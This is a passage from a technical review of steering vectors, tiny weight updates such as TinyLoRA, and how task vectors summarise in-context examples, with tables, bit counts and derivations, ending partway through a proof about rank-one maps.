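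The vector in the last layer, which no later layer processes, mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, the model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the effect of a 57,344-bit vector here fits into the roughly 17 bits needed to pick one token, and the rest of its capacity seems to do little.

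The vector in the second-to-last layer did more. It acted mainly through the multilayer perceptron in the final layer and changed little about which tokens the attention heads attended to. It favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too early. It also favoured symbols that begin a new line or a comment in code. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed similar but weaker effects, and its favoured first word was "Step".

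How much such a vector helps depends on the model that receives it. When Sinii and colleagues moved a full set of vectors from Qwen2.5 1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, the set produced 94% of the gain that the recipient's own vectors gave. But vectors from Qwen2.5 Math 7B made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

### Training without the answers

The vectors above learned from correct answers. In September 2026, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, did without them. Their model solves each problem many times, and training rewards the solutions that agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. They trained one offset for each of the 28 layers of two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters and added it to the output of the perceptron, which then goes into the residual stream. With a width of 3,584, this makes 100,352 numbers,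 or 1.6 million bits. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the scores were:

| What changed, and the source of rewards | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Offsets, majority answers | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Offsets, correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| All weights, majority answers | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| All weights, correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

Training on correct answers instead of majority answers did not improve the offsets, but it added almost 11 points to full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B. Perhaps offsets can do little more than make the model settle on answers it already favours. Consistent with this, a majority vote over the untrained model's own answers scored 73.4%, only 3.3 points below 76.7%. However, full fine-tuning may have reached 87.9% partly by memorising answers, because training and testing used the same 500 problems. The offsets learned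 something more general, since those trained on majority answers raised Qwen2.5 7B from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other MATH problems.

Updates with the same number of parameters can differ in accuracy. Vakada and colleagues trained a LoRA update with as many parameters as the offsets, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 69.3% with LoRA, compared with 76.7% with the offsets. Another method of the same size, which makes the change depend on the activation, averaged 67.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 13 points between runs. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the update can move the model in directions that reduce the training loss. Among nine vectors of equal size in different layers, those that captured more of the training gradient tended to reach higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

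The same method also raised scores by 3.5 to 5.9 points on questions about images and audio, but these gains are less convincing. About two thirds of the improvement on the audio benchmark came from one type of question, which asks how many words contain a stressed or unstressed sound. The model's written reasoning did not support its answers to these questions, so it had probably learned which numbers tend to be right.

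### Thirteen numbers

The smallest updates are changes to weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W and keep only its two strongest pairs of input and output directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the strengths v₁ to vᵤ. Every layer can share the same strengths, so the method can train as few as one number for the whole model.

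The effect of a change to W depends on the activation that W multiplies, so it can differ between inputs, whereas a fixed offset is the same for every input. The bit count of a TinyLoRA update therefore shows how few bits can specify a change to the model, but not that an offset with as few bits would work.

With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the update takes up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The random matrices and the decomposition do not count, because anyone with the frozen model and the random seed can recreate them. Reinforcement learning with these 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. After training on the harder MATH problems, the same model scored as follows:

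| Numbers trained | Bits | Average of six benchmarks | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1 | 74.6 | 16.0 |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 |
| 392 | 6,272 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 16.7 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 122 billion | 55.2 | 78.2 | 20.0 |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students. On average, 208 bits recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 3,136 bits recovered 87%.

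In this second experiment, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%, and the 13-number update raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The untrained score comes from earlier work with its own evaluation setup. If the setup alone can shift that score by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain in the headline result may come from a change in how the model presents its answers. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that only the style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

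### Rewards and demonstrations

Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, improved the model much less with the same tiny updates. It reached 83% on GSM8K with an update of 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information in the training data. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so k attempts at a problem provide at most k useful bits. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the rewards amount to at most 90,000 bits. A written solution contains far more information, but most of it concerns wording and layout. Supervised training doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest, so it pushes the model to store them all. With rewards, details unrelated to success average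 out over many attempts.

This is a hypothesis, and a later result suggests that it is incomplete. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large LoRA update with reinforcement learning, then used that model as a teacher for a TinyLoRA student. The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher provided a target for every token. On mathematics, this gave training rewards 10% higher on average than direct reinforcement learning with the same number of steps. A detailed signal can evidently fit into a tiny update too, at least if it concerns text the student wrote. The weakness of supervised training may come more from imitating someone else's solutions than from the number of bits in them.

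The compressed students kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. Tiny updates are therefore useful outside mathematics too.

Zhu and colleagues wanted small updates because they make it possible to guarantee accuracy on new problems. A 208-bit update has at most 2²⁰⁸ possible values, which limits how well training can fit the training problems by luck. If one draws enough answers per problem, their theorem puts accuracy on new problems no lower than training accuracy minus

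√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With C = 208, m = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 10 percentage points. With the 1.6 million bits of the label-free offsets, it would be far more than 100 points, and the guarantee would be empty. Those offsets still worked on new problems. They just contain too many bits for this theorem to explain why.

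### Where tiny updates fall short

Qwen models improve with tiny updates much more readily than other models do. Morris and colleagues report that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. The Qwen models may have seen similar problems before, in which case the update needs to add less.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (October 2026) tested this more widely, with ten models from four families. An update with so few numbers can be found without gradients, by trying different values, counting how many problems the model solves with each, and using a statistical model to choose what to try next. On Qwen2.5 7B, this search gained 10.3 points on MATH-500 with four numbers, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning gained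 at most 1.9 points with up to four numbers, and the search gained about as much. Since two very different methods gained so little, changes along those few directions probably can't improve these three models much.

Even on Qwen2.5 7B, using 256 numbers improved the model by 16.9 points, while a LoRA update with 81 million improved it by 28.5. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the model in the 13-number result, had little left to gain in their setup, where LoRA improved it by only 2.9 points.

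Training very few parameters also falls short of full fine-tuning on hard problems. When Morris and colleagues trained 392 parameters in Qwen2.5 Math 7B, its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, but full fine-tuning raised it to 40.0%. On MATH-500, the two methods were only about five points apart.

The updates differ enormously in size, even though people describe all of them as small:

| Update | Kind | Numbers | Bits at 16 each |
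|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer, Llama 3.1 8B | activation offsets | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
| One label-free offset per layer, Qwen2.5 7B | activation offsets | 100,352 | 1,605,632 |
| One vector in one layer, Qwen2.5 Math 7B | activation offset | 3,584 | 57,344 |
| TinyLoRA with 13 numbers | weight change | 13 | 208 |
| TinyLoRA with 4 numbers | weight change | 4 | 64 |

### Does reinforcement learning only bring out existing abilities?

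Many researchers take results like these as evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model (the model before this training) already has. Sinii and colleagues drew this conclusion from their 2025 experiments, with the stated working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. Because that assumption is very close to the conclusion, the experiments support the conclusion less than they seem to.

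The bit counts support the weaker claim that if 208 bits are enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour has a short description in terms of what the frozen model can do. The model may still never have shown it. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If a small update raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve it 12% of the time. The update puts the solution within practical reach using steps the model could already take. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works by improving small steps until they combine into lines of reasoning that the base model lacked, and it counts the result as a new capability.

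The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has only become more reliable should beat its base model when each has one attempt, but the base model should catch up when both have hundreds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that found this pattern, with the base model sometimes ahead at large k. The test is weaker on benchmarks with short answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

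Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to locate the gain more directly, using 120 AIME problems on which reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3 4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution helped a little on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. It should have had the same effect as training if training only made the base model's likely outputs more likely. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's most common opening, raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

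Next they let the base model write the solution, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. That happened at about 4% of positions, and the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at such positions gave only 14.7%, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

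This fits the view that the base model can produce most of a solution, but it counts against the gain being only a matter of style, because the helpful tokens came from a trained model that had read the problem and the solution so far. The mixed solutions were about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% is roughly 250 tokens per solution. Listing their positions alone would take around 1,500 bits, and the list differs for each solution. A fixed vector cannot contain all these lists. It would have to change what the frozen layers compute so that they produce such tokens where needed, and the single word "Alright" achieved only part of that.

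*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour at the edge of what it can do. Far beyond that edge, the usual methods can get no signal, because they compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, and all the rewards are equal if every attempt fails. According to the survey, learning from a stronger model can expand what a model can solve. The missing information then comes from the teacher, and it may not fit into a few hundred bits.

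## When does a vector keep everything the examples said about the task?

Ten worked examples contain much more information than a model needs to identify the task. They also specify which words the user picked and in what order, and a summary can drop those details without losing information about the task. A summary is *sufficient* when it predicts the outputs as well as the full set of examples does.

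To make this exact, let T be the task, X the examples and S a summary computed from X. S is sufficient for T if

P(T | S) = P(T | X)

for every set of examples that could occur. Someone who sees only S then has the same beliefs about the task as someone who has read all the examples, and makes the same predictions for new inputs. If the examples leave some doubt about the task, a sufficient summary leaves the same doubt.

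The *data-processing inequality* states that a summary never contains more information about the task than the examples did:

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; X)

The two sides are equal exactly when S is sufficient. The inequality also holds at every later step, so information lost at one step cannot be recovered afterward. When Hendel and colleagues copied one activation into a run without examples, the later layers could get information about the task only from that vector. When the examples are in the prompt, later layers can attend to them again, so a model can do well even if no single activation is sufficient.

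### How many numbers a coin needs

Suppose a friend picks one of two coins at random and starts tossing it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and each tail divides them by four. After h heads and t tails, the log-odds are

log₂ [P(A | tosses) / P(B | tosses)] = 2h − 2t

This one number is sufficient. Four heads in a row give 8 bits, or odds of 256 to 1, and so do seven heads and three tails in any order.

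With K candidate coins, it is enough to keep K − 1 numbers, which are the log-odds of each of the other coins against one reference coin. The same is true of K candidate tasks of any kind, because their probabilities add up to 1, so K − 1 of them determine the last. Sometimes fewer numbers are enough. For coins, all the log-odds can be computed from h and t, so two numbers are enough even with 100 candidates.

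If the coin could have any bias at all, the summary has to keep the counts. When every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss lands heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). The table compares the two situations for three records in which heads lead by four:

| Tosses seen | Chance of heads next, if the coin is A or B | Chance of heads next, if any bias is possible |
|---|---|---|
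| 4 heads, 0 tails | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 70 heads, 66 tails | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The lead is sufficient if the coin is A or B, but loses most of what matters if the coin is unknown. So whether a vector is sufficient depends on which tasks are possible.

A sufficient summary can also take very few bits. The number of heads in 100 coin tosses has 101 possible values, so it takes at most 6.7 bits, while the full sequence can take 100.

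### Belief states in small transformers

A transformer can look back at its whole prompt, so it may not need to compute a summary of it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether it computes one anyway. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens. After each token, the observer updates a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each hidden state.

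One of their examples is a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts by seeing "01" knows the random bit comes next. An observer who starts by seeing "10" can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give the next token a 50% chance of being 0, but their predictions for later tokens differ. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would mix up the two cases and make avoidable mistakes later.

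For a machine with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the ideal belief state from the 64 numbers in the final layer's activation. The ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted on a triangle, and the regression recovered it. The regression also worked on the 80% of the data left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal vanished, so it was not an artifact of the regression.

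Another machine emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear map could not recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but it could from the activations of all layers at one position, joined into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the ideal ones (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore carried more information than predicting the next token requires, spread across layers.

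A linear regression can miss information that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and it can't show that the model uses the information recovered. The machines also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect belief states to have more dimensions than the residual stream, which would force the model to compress them. They leave open what information such a model would keep.

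### Mixtures of task vectors

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong connected these belief states with task vectors. They trained small transformers from scratch on three families of tasks. The first uses rolls of a loaded six-sided die, and the task is the die's six probabilities. The second is linear regression with six hidden weights. The third uses sequences of six symbols in which the next symbol depends on the current one (a Markov chain), and the task is the table of transition probabilities.

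They define the task vector θₖ as the average activation on long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. They then state four properties that activations may or may not have:

- P0, stability: after a long enough sequence, the activation depends only on the task and the current token.
- P1, decoupling: the task and the token make separate contributions that add up, so the activation is roughly μ + θₖ + ν, where μ is the overall average and ν depends only on the current token.
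- P2, interpolation: after a short sequence, the activation contains a convex mixture of task vectors, β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + …, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
- P3, posterior alignment: each weight βₖ is close to the probability of task k given the sequence so far.

Suppose a model has learned three loaded dice, and the rolls so far make them 70%, 20% and 10% likely. By P3, the activation should contain 0.7θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.1θ₃. Since the weights add up to 1, only two are free, the same K − 1 as for the coins. The task vectors θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the corners of a triangle, and the activation moves from the centre towards one corner as evidence builds up.

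With three tasks in each family, the measurements mostly agreed with this picture. At the end of a sequence, the task and the current token together explained more than 91% of the variation in the activations in every layer reported, and the mixture weights closely followed the exact probabilities. The picture did not hold in the last layers, especially for the Markov chains, where a mixture explained only 52–60% of the variation. There the network is turning the task information into a prediction for the next token, which may also be why task vectors taken from middle layers work best.

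Yan and colleagues also replaced the mixture inside an activation with one whose weights they chose at random. If the weights act as beliefs, the model should then predict as if it held those beliefs. The divergence between its predictions and those implied by the weights fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. When they used the same plane but swapped or rotated the corners, the divergence stayed high, at 0.14 to 0.20.

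They also prove that two more transformer layers can in principle turn such a mixture into the ideal prediction, by looking up each task's prediction and averaging these predictions with the mixture's weights. The proof assumes, among other things, that the task and token vectors are all linearly independent, which requires a width at least as large as the number of tasks and tokens combined. Real language models can perform too many tasks to meet this requirement.

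### New tasks do not fit between the old ones

A mixture of known dice describes a new die poorly. The sufficient summary for an unknown die is the number of times each face came up, like the counts of heads and tails for an unknown coin. Yan and colleagues asked where a model keeps such a summary. They trained models on three major tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of minor tasks that shared the other 10%. With few minor tasks, a model treated a new task as a mixture of the ones it had learned. With many, it began to predict from counts, or from their equivalent in the other task families. The amount of data per minor task seemed to drive the change. Making the model wider only delayed the change, and when they added minor tasks while keeping the data per task fixed, it did not happen within the range they tested.

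They prove that a model which predicts new tasks well can't always keep its activations near the span of its task vectors. Let d₀ be the number of independent directions in which the correct predictions vary from task to task, and k the number of directions that the task vectors span. Over some range of new tasks, the greatest distance between an activation and that span is at least

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

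Here δ is the largest prediction error, L is how strongly predictions respond to a change in the activation, and c and C are constants that depend on the range of tasks but not on d₀ or k. As d₀/k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. Predictions can then be accurate (a small δ) only if the activations lie outside the span.

This counting argument is similar to the one for storage capacity. If predictions vary in ten directions and the model has to distinguish only three levels in each, it needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different activations. A plane has room for only 10,000 if the later layers can distinguish 100 positions along each of its two axes. The model then has to represent the remaining tasks outside the plane, or its later layers have to respond to much smaller differences.

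The theorem requires d₀ to be much larger than k, but for the dice it is only 2.5 times as large, because six probabilities that add up to 1 vary in five directions and three task vectors span two. At that ratio, the formula above never gives a positive distance, although a fuller version of the theorem can. The evidence that these models leave the span is therefore mainly experimental. In one test, Yan and colleagues removed the task-vector directions from the activations. In another, they removed a few directions at right angles to the task vectors, which they had found to matter for the minor tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal destroyed. Values above 100% mean that the model did worse than with no context.

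| Family | Task-vector directions removed: major tasks | Same: new tasks | Other directions removed: major tasks | Same: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions instead destroyed only 2–3%. Any two small subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are nearly at right angles by chance, so the angle alone is weak evidence, but Yan and colleagues could track it during training in the Markov model. Early in training, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the task vectors five to nine times as much as random directions would. The overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

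In the dice models, these other directions tracked simple token statistics and, in later layers, increasingly the face counts. In the regression model, they tracked the predicted answer for the current input and hardly tracked the estimated weights. Two directions could not have held six weights anyway. Copying this part of the activation into a run with a different input would transfer an answer rather than the task. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy word because of the same risk.

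The researchers found a similar pattern in 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. With more examples, activations for familiar word tasks such as antonyms moved towards the matching task vector. Activations for unnatural variants, which change the input word or the answer in a strange way, stayed almost at right angles to the task vectors. In another test, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Nobody knows the exact probabilities in a case like this, so the result supports P3 only in a general way. The researchers also did not intervene on the pretrained models.

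### When no compact summary forms

This account does not hold for a fourth type of task, in which a balanced string of 20 brackets (a shorter example is "(()())") is scattered among random tokens. Each of the 16,796 possible strings counts as one task. To predict the next bracket, the model has to keep track of which earlier brackets are still open, however far back they are.

A transformer trained on these sequences came close to the best possible loss, but even P0 did not hold. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The number of open brackets left 58–84% of it unexplained, while the full list of brackets so far left only about 3%. So the activation kept the information as a record of the whole string, not as a short summary. A short summary may exist in principle, because if every balanced string is equally likely,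 the number of open brackets and the number of brackets still to come are enough to predict the next one. The model may not have found that solution.

Long memory alone does not cause the failure. Yan and colleagues also trained on chains in which the next symbol depends on the last ten, and the four properties still held when defined in terms of the last ten tokens instead of only the current one.

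### One activation or an average of many

The activations that a prompt produces across all layers and positions are trivially sufficient, because those at the first layer still identify every token. A single activation may not be sufficient. In the small example of the machine with 36 belief states, the beliefs could be read from all layers together but not from any single layer. Many published task vectors are averages over activations from many prompts rather than single activations.

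Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, compared single activations with averages. They used simple letter and list tasks, such as "next letter" or "first item of the list", and measured how much activations vary within a task relative to the distance between tasks:

(variance within task 1 + variance within task 2) / (2 × squared distance between their averages)

If both variances are 2 and the squared distance is 8, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters. In Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba (which has no attention), the ratio fell through the early layers, reached its minimum somewhere in the middle and then rose. The layer with the lowest ratio was also the best layer for extracting a task vector. The ratio did not dip in an untrained model.

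Separate clusters show that an activation identifies the task among those tested. Identifying one of five equally likely letter tasks takes only 2.3 bits, so the activation could still have lost finer information that would matter for a larger set of tasks.

Another result suggests that single activations are not quite sufficient even here. If examples are independent, their order carries no information about the task, so a sufficient summary should not depend on it. Jiang and colleagues found that a wrong example did more damage near the end of the prompt than near the beginning, and that its effect faded as more correct examples followed. Still, accuracy hardly fell until about 40% of the examples were wrong.

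Inserting the average vector gave higher accuracy than inserting vectors from individual prompts. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the average draws on more data. These experiments usually use 100 prompts of 15 examples each, so the average combines 1,500 examples. It also uses the researcher's knowledge that all the prompts show the same task. But averaging removes everything that differs between prompts. For example, if half of the prompts use British spelling and half American, the average can't record which spelling a particular prompt used, though that prompt's own activation might.

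Jiang and colleagues split the error of a single vector into two parts. The bias is the distance between the average vector for K examples and the one that infinitely many examples would give, and the variance is the spread of individual vectors around their average. Both fell roughly in proportion to 1/K. Uncertainty about which of several known candidates is correct should shrink faster; in the two-coin case, it shrinks about exponentially with the number of tosses. If attention simply averages over the examples, the error should fall as 1/K, and the researchers prove that a simplified attention layer behaves this way. These models may therefore form their vectors more by averaging than by exactly updating beliefs.

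### Why one coin works and two coins fail

The vectors discussed so far come from examples. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly and asked when they can make a frozen model predict as well as possible. They used a *soft prefix*, a short series of trained input vectors placed before the data. The prefix is optimal if the model's state after the prefix is a sufficient statistic for the target and the model still processes later tokens normally.

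They first trained a transformer and a recurrent network on tosses of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly at random. The models learned to predict almost like an observer who counts the heads and tails. Then they froze the weights and trained a prefix for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With a soft prefix of six vectors, both models predicted as well as someone who knows the coin's bias.

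The trained vectors put the model in a state that no prefix of six ordinary tosses could produce. After one head and five tails, an ideal observer would put the chance of heads at 25%, and after six tails, at 12.5%. In both cases the observer would still be quite unsure of the bias.

The next task was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. Each sequence used only one of them, picked with equal probability. No prefix reached the best possible score, and lengthening the soft prefix from 6 to 25 vectors did not help. Retraining the weights worked, as did a LoRA update for the transformer.

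The model starts with a flat belief, in which all biases p are equally likely. Each head multiplies this belief by p and each tail by 1 − p, so after h heads and t tails it is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ, a curve that never has more than one peak. The mixture has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between, so no series of tosses can produce it.

After five heads, five tails and one more head, someone who knows that there are only two coins puts the chance of another head at 68%. An observer who started out considering every bias equally likely puts it at 54%, because a nearly fair coin now seems likely. Adding a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would only make that observer more confident that the coin is fair.

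This argument strictly applies only to prefixes of ordinary tosses, so soft prefixes could have escaped it. They improved the score on the mixture, but not to the optimum. Six vectors of 128 numbers have ample room for "20% or 80%, equally likely", so lack of space can't be the explanation. With an untrained transformer, a soft prefix came fairly close to the optimum, though its predictions got worse after the 50 tosses it was trained for. The pretrained model had learned to update beliefs in a way that didn't suit the mixture.

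Genewein and colleagues list several exceptions. If the training data had contained only the two coins, the model would start with the right mixture and need no prefix. Similarly, the models of Yan and colleagues had learned three separate tasks and could be set to any mixture of them. Whether a vector can convey "one of these two tasks, and the input will show which" thus depends on whether the frozen model already treats the two tasks as separate candidates.

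Genewein and colleagues tested prefixes rather than offsets in a middle layer, but their result suggests a danger in averaging activations. In their models, one main direction of the internal state varied with the proportion of heads. Averaging activations from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time would probably give something like the activation for a fair coin.

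### Steering as a shift in belief

Steering vectors usually go into a run that has a prompt of its own, so their effect has to combine with whatever the prompt says. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both act on the same quantity, the log-odds of a belief. Let c be the hypothesis that the model should answer as a certain persona. After N examples of that persona's answers, and with a steering vector added at strength m, their equation is

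log-odds of c = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

The number b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. Steering adds a × m whatever the input, so it acts like a change in the prior. The examples add evidence in proportion to γ. Because α lies between 0 and 1, later examples add less than earlier ones. This fits earlier measurements of language models but differs from the coins, where every toss counts the same. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

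With the made-up values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds has these effects:

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The same vector seems nearly useless without examples and powerful with 16, although it adds the same amount to the log-odds each time. It also lowers the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not, from 36 to 16. In general this crossover point is

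N* = (−(a × m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, built the steering vectors by subtracting average activations, and fitted the equation's four constants. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at r = 0.98, and predicted and actual crossover points at r = 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was about as high in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

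The fit is good for an equation with four constants, but it describes averages over many prompts, and individual answers follow it less closely. It also holds only for moderate steering strengths. With much stronger steering, answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

In Yan and colleagues' mixtures of task vectors, an activation's position follows the probability of each task, whereas Bigelow and colleagues assume that it follows the log-odds. Between about 20% and 80%, the two scales are almost proportional, and experiments would have trouble distinguishing them. They differ near certainty. Beliefs of 99% and 99.99% are almost the same point on the probability scale, but in the example of coins A and B, the 99.99% belief takes about twice as many contrary tosses to undo. A vector that stored only a rough probability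 would lose that difference. A model that can reread its examples may not need the vector to preserve it, but when the vector replaces the examples, the model has no other source for it.

In the additive equation, adding a constant can have the same effect as adding a certain number of examples. With the values above, the steering vector has the same effect as the first four examples, or as the twenty from the 17th through the 36th. It doesn't change γ, so it can't make the model give more or less weight to the examples that follow. With three candidate personas, there are two log-odds to set, and changing a single vector's strength can only move both in a fixed ratio. A constant shift also can't make the model more likely to adopt a persona for some questions and less likely for others, as a rule such as refusing only harmful requests would require.

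## Which mappings can one added vector not produce?

Most of the task vectors described so far make a model apply a rule in one direction, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals. A prompt can also combine both directions. When Llama 7B is given examples such as "a → A, B → b, c → C" and then "D →", it answers correctly every time. With a task vector extracted from prompts like this, it is right only 55% of the time, compared with 91% and 99% for the vectors for the two separate directions.

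The swap needs hardly any extra information, because the model only has to check whether the input is a capital, and it can read the input directly. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* because their theory predicted the failure.

### One blended example

One conjecture is that a task vector works like a single worked example, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. For prompt pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), this combined example has the input β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and the output β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ, with the same weights β in both.

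They derived this for small transformers with a simplified form of attention, trained on random linear regression problems. Each example took up three tokens: the input, a blank token in place of the arrow, and the output. In the solutions they derived, the first layer joins each input to its output, and each arrow token collects a weighted sum of all the pairs. The weights of the models they trained also had this structure. When they moved an arrow's activation into a prompt with no examples, the model did about as well as it did with one ordinary example.

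Larger language models show some of the same signs. In one model, the final arrow drew on every example's answer at layer 12, and inserting the vector worked best at layer 13. Changing a late example also altered the vector more than changing an early one, as the theory predicts for models that process text from left to right.

### Why one example gives a rank-one map

Ordinary attention turns its scores into weights that add up to 1. The simplified version skips this step. It compares the new input x with each example's input by taking a dot product, and adds up the outputs in proportion:

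prediction = y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x) = YXᵀx

Here the columns of X and Y are the example inputs and outputs, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. The layer therefore acts like the matrix W = YXᵀ. One step of gradient descent on the squared error from W = 0 gives the same matrix.

Each example contributes a matrix yᵢxᵢᵀ of rank one, which means that its output is always a multiple of yᵢ, whatever the input. The sum of n such matrices can have a rank of up to n. If the only example is the blended one, with input Xβ and output Yβ, then

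W = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of Yβ.

For example, suppose the task is to swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompt shows both directions. For the input (1, 0), the dot products with the two example inputs are 1 and 0, so the layer correctly predicts (0, 1). If the two examples are blended with weights of ½ each, the blended input and the blended output are both (½, ½). Either input then has a dot product of ½ with the blended input, so the layer predicts (¼, ¼) for both, because the blend doesn't contain which output belongs to which input.

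Dong and colleagues prove that other weights do not help. A two-way task requires y = Wx and x = Wy, where neither x nor y is zero. If W has rank one, all its outputs are multiples of the same vector. Both x and y are outputs of W, so y = cx for some number c. Then

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

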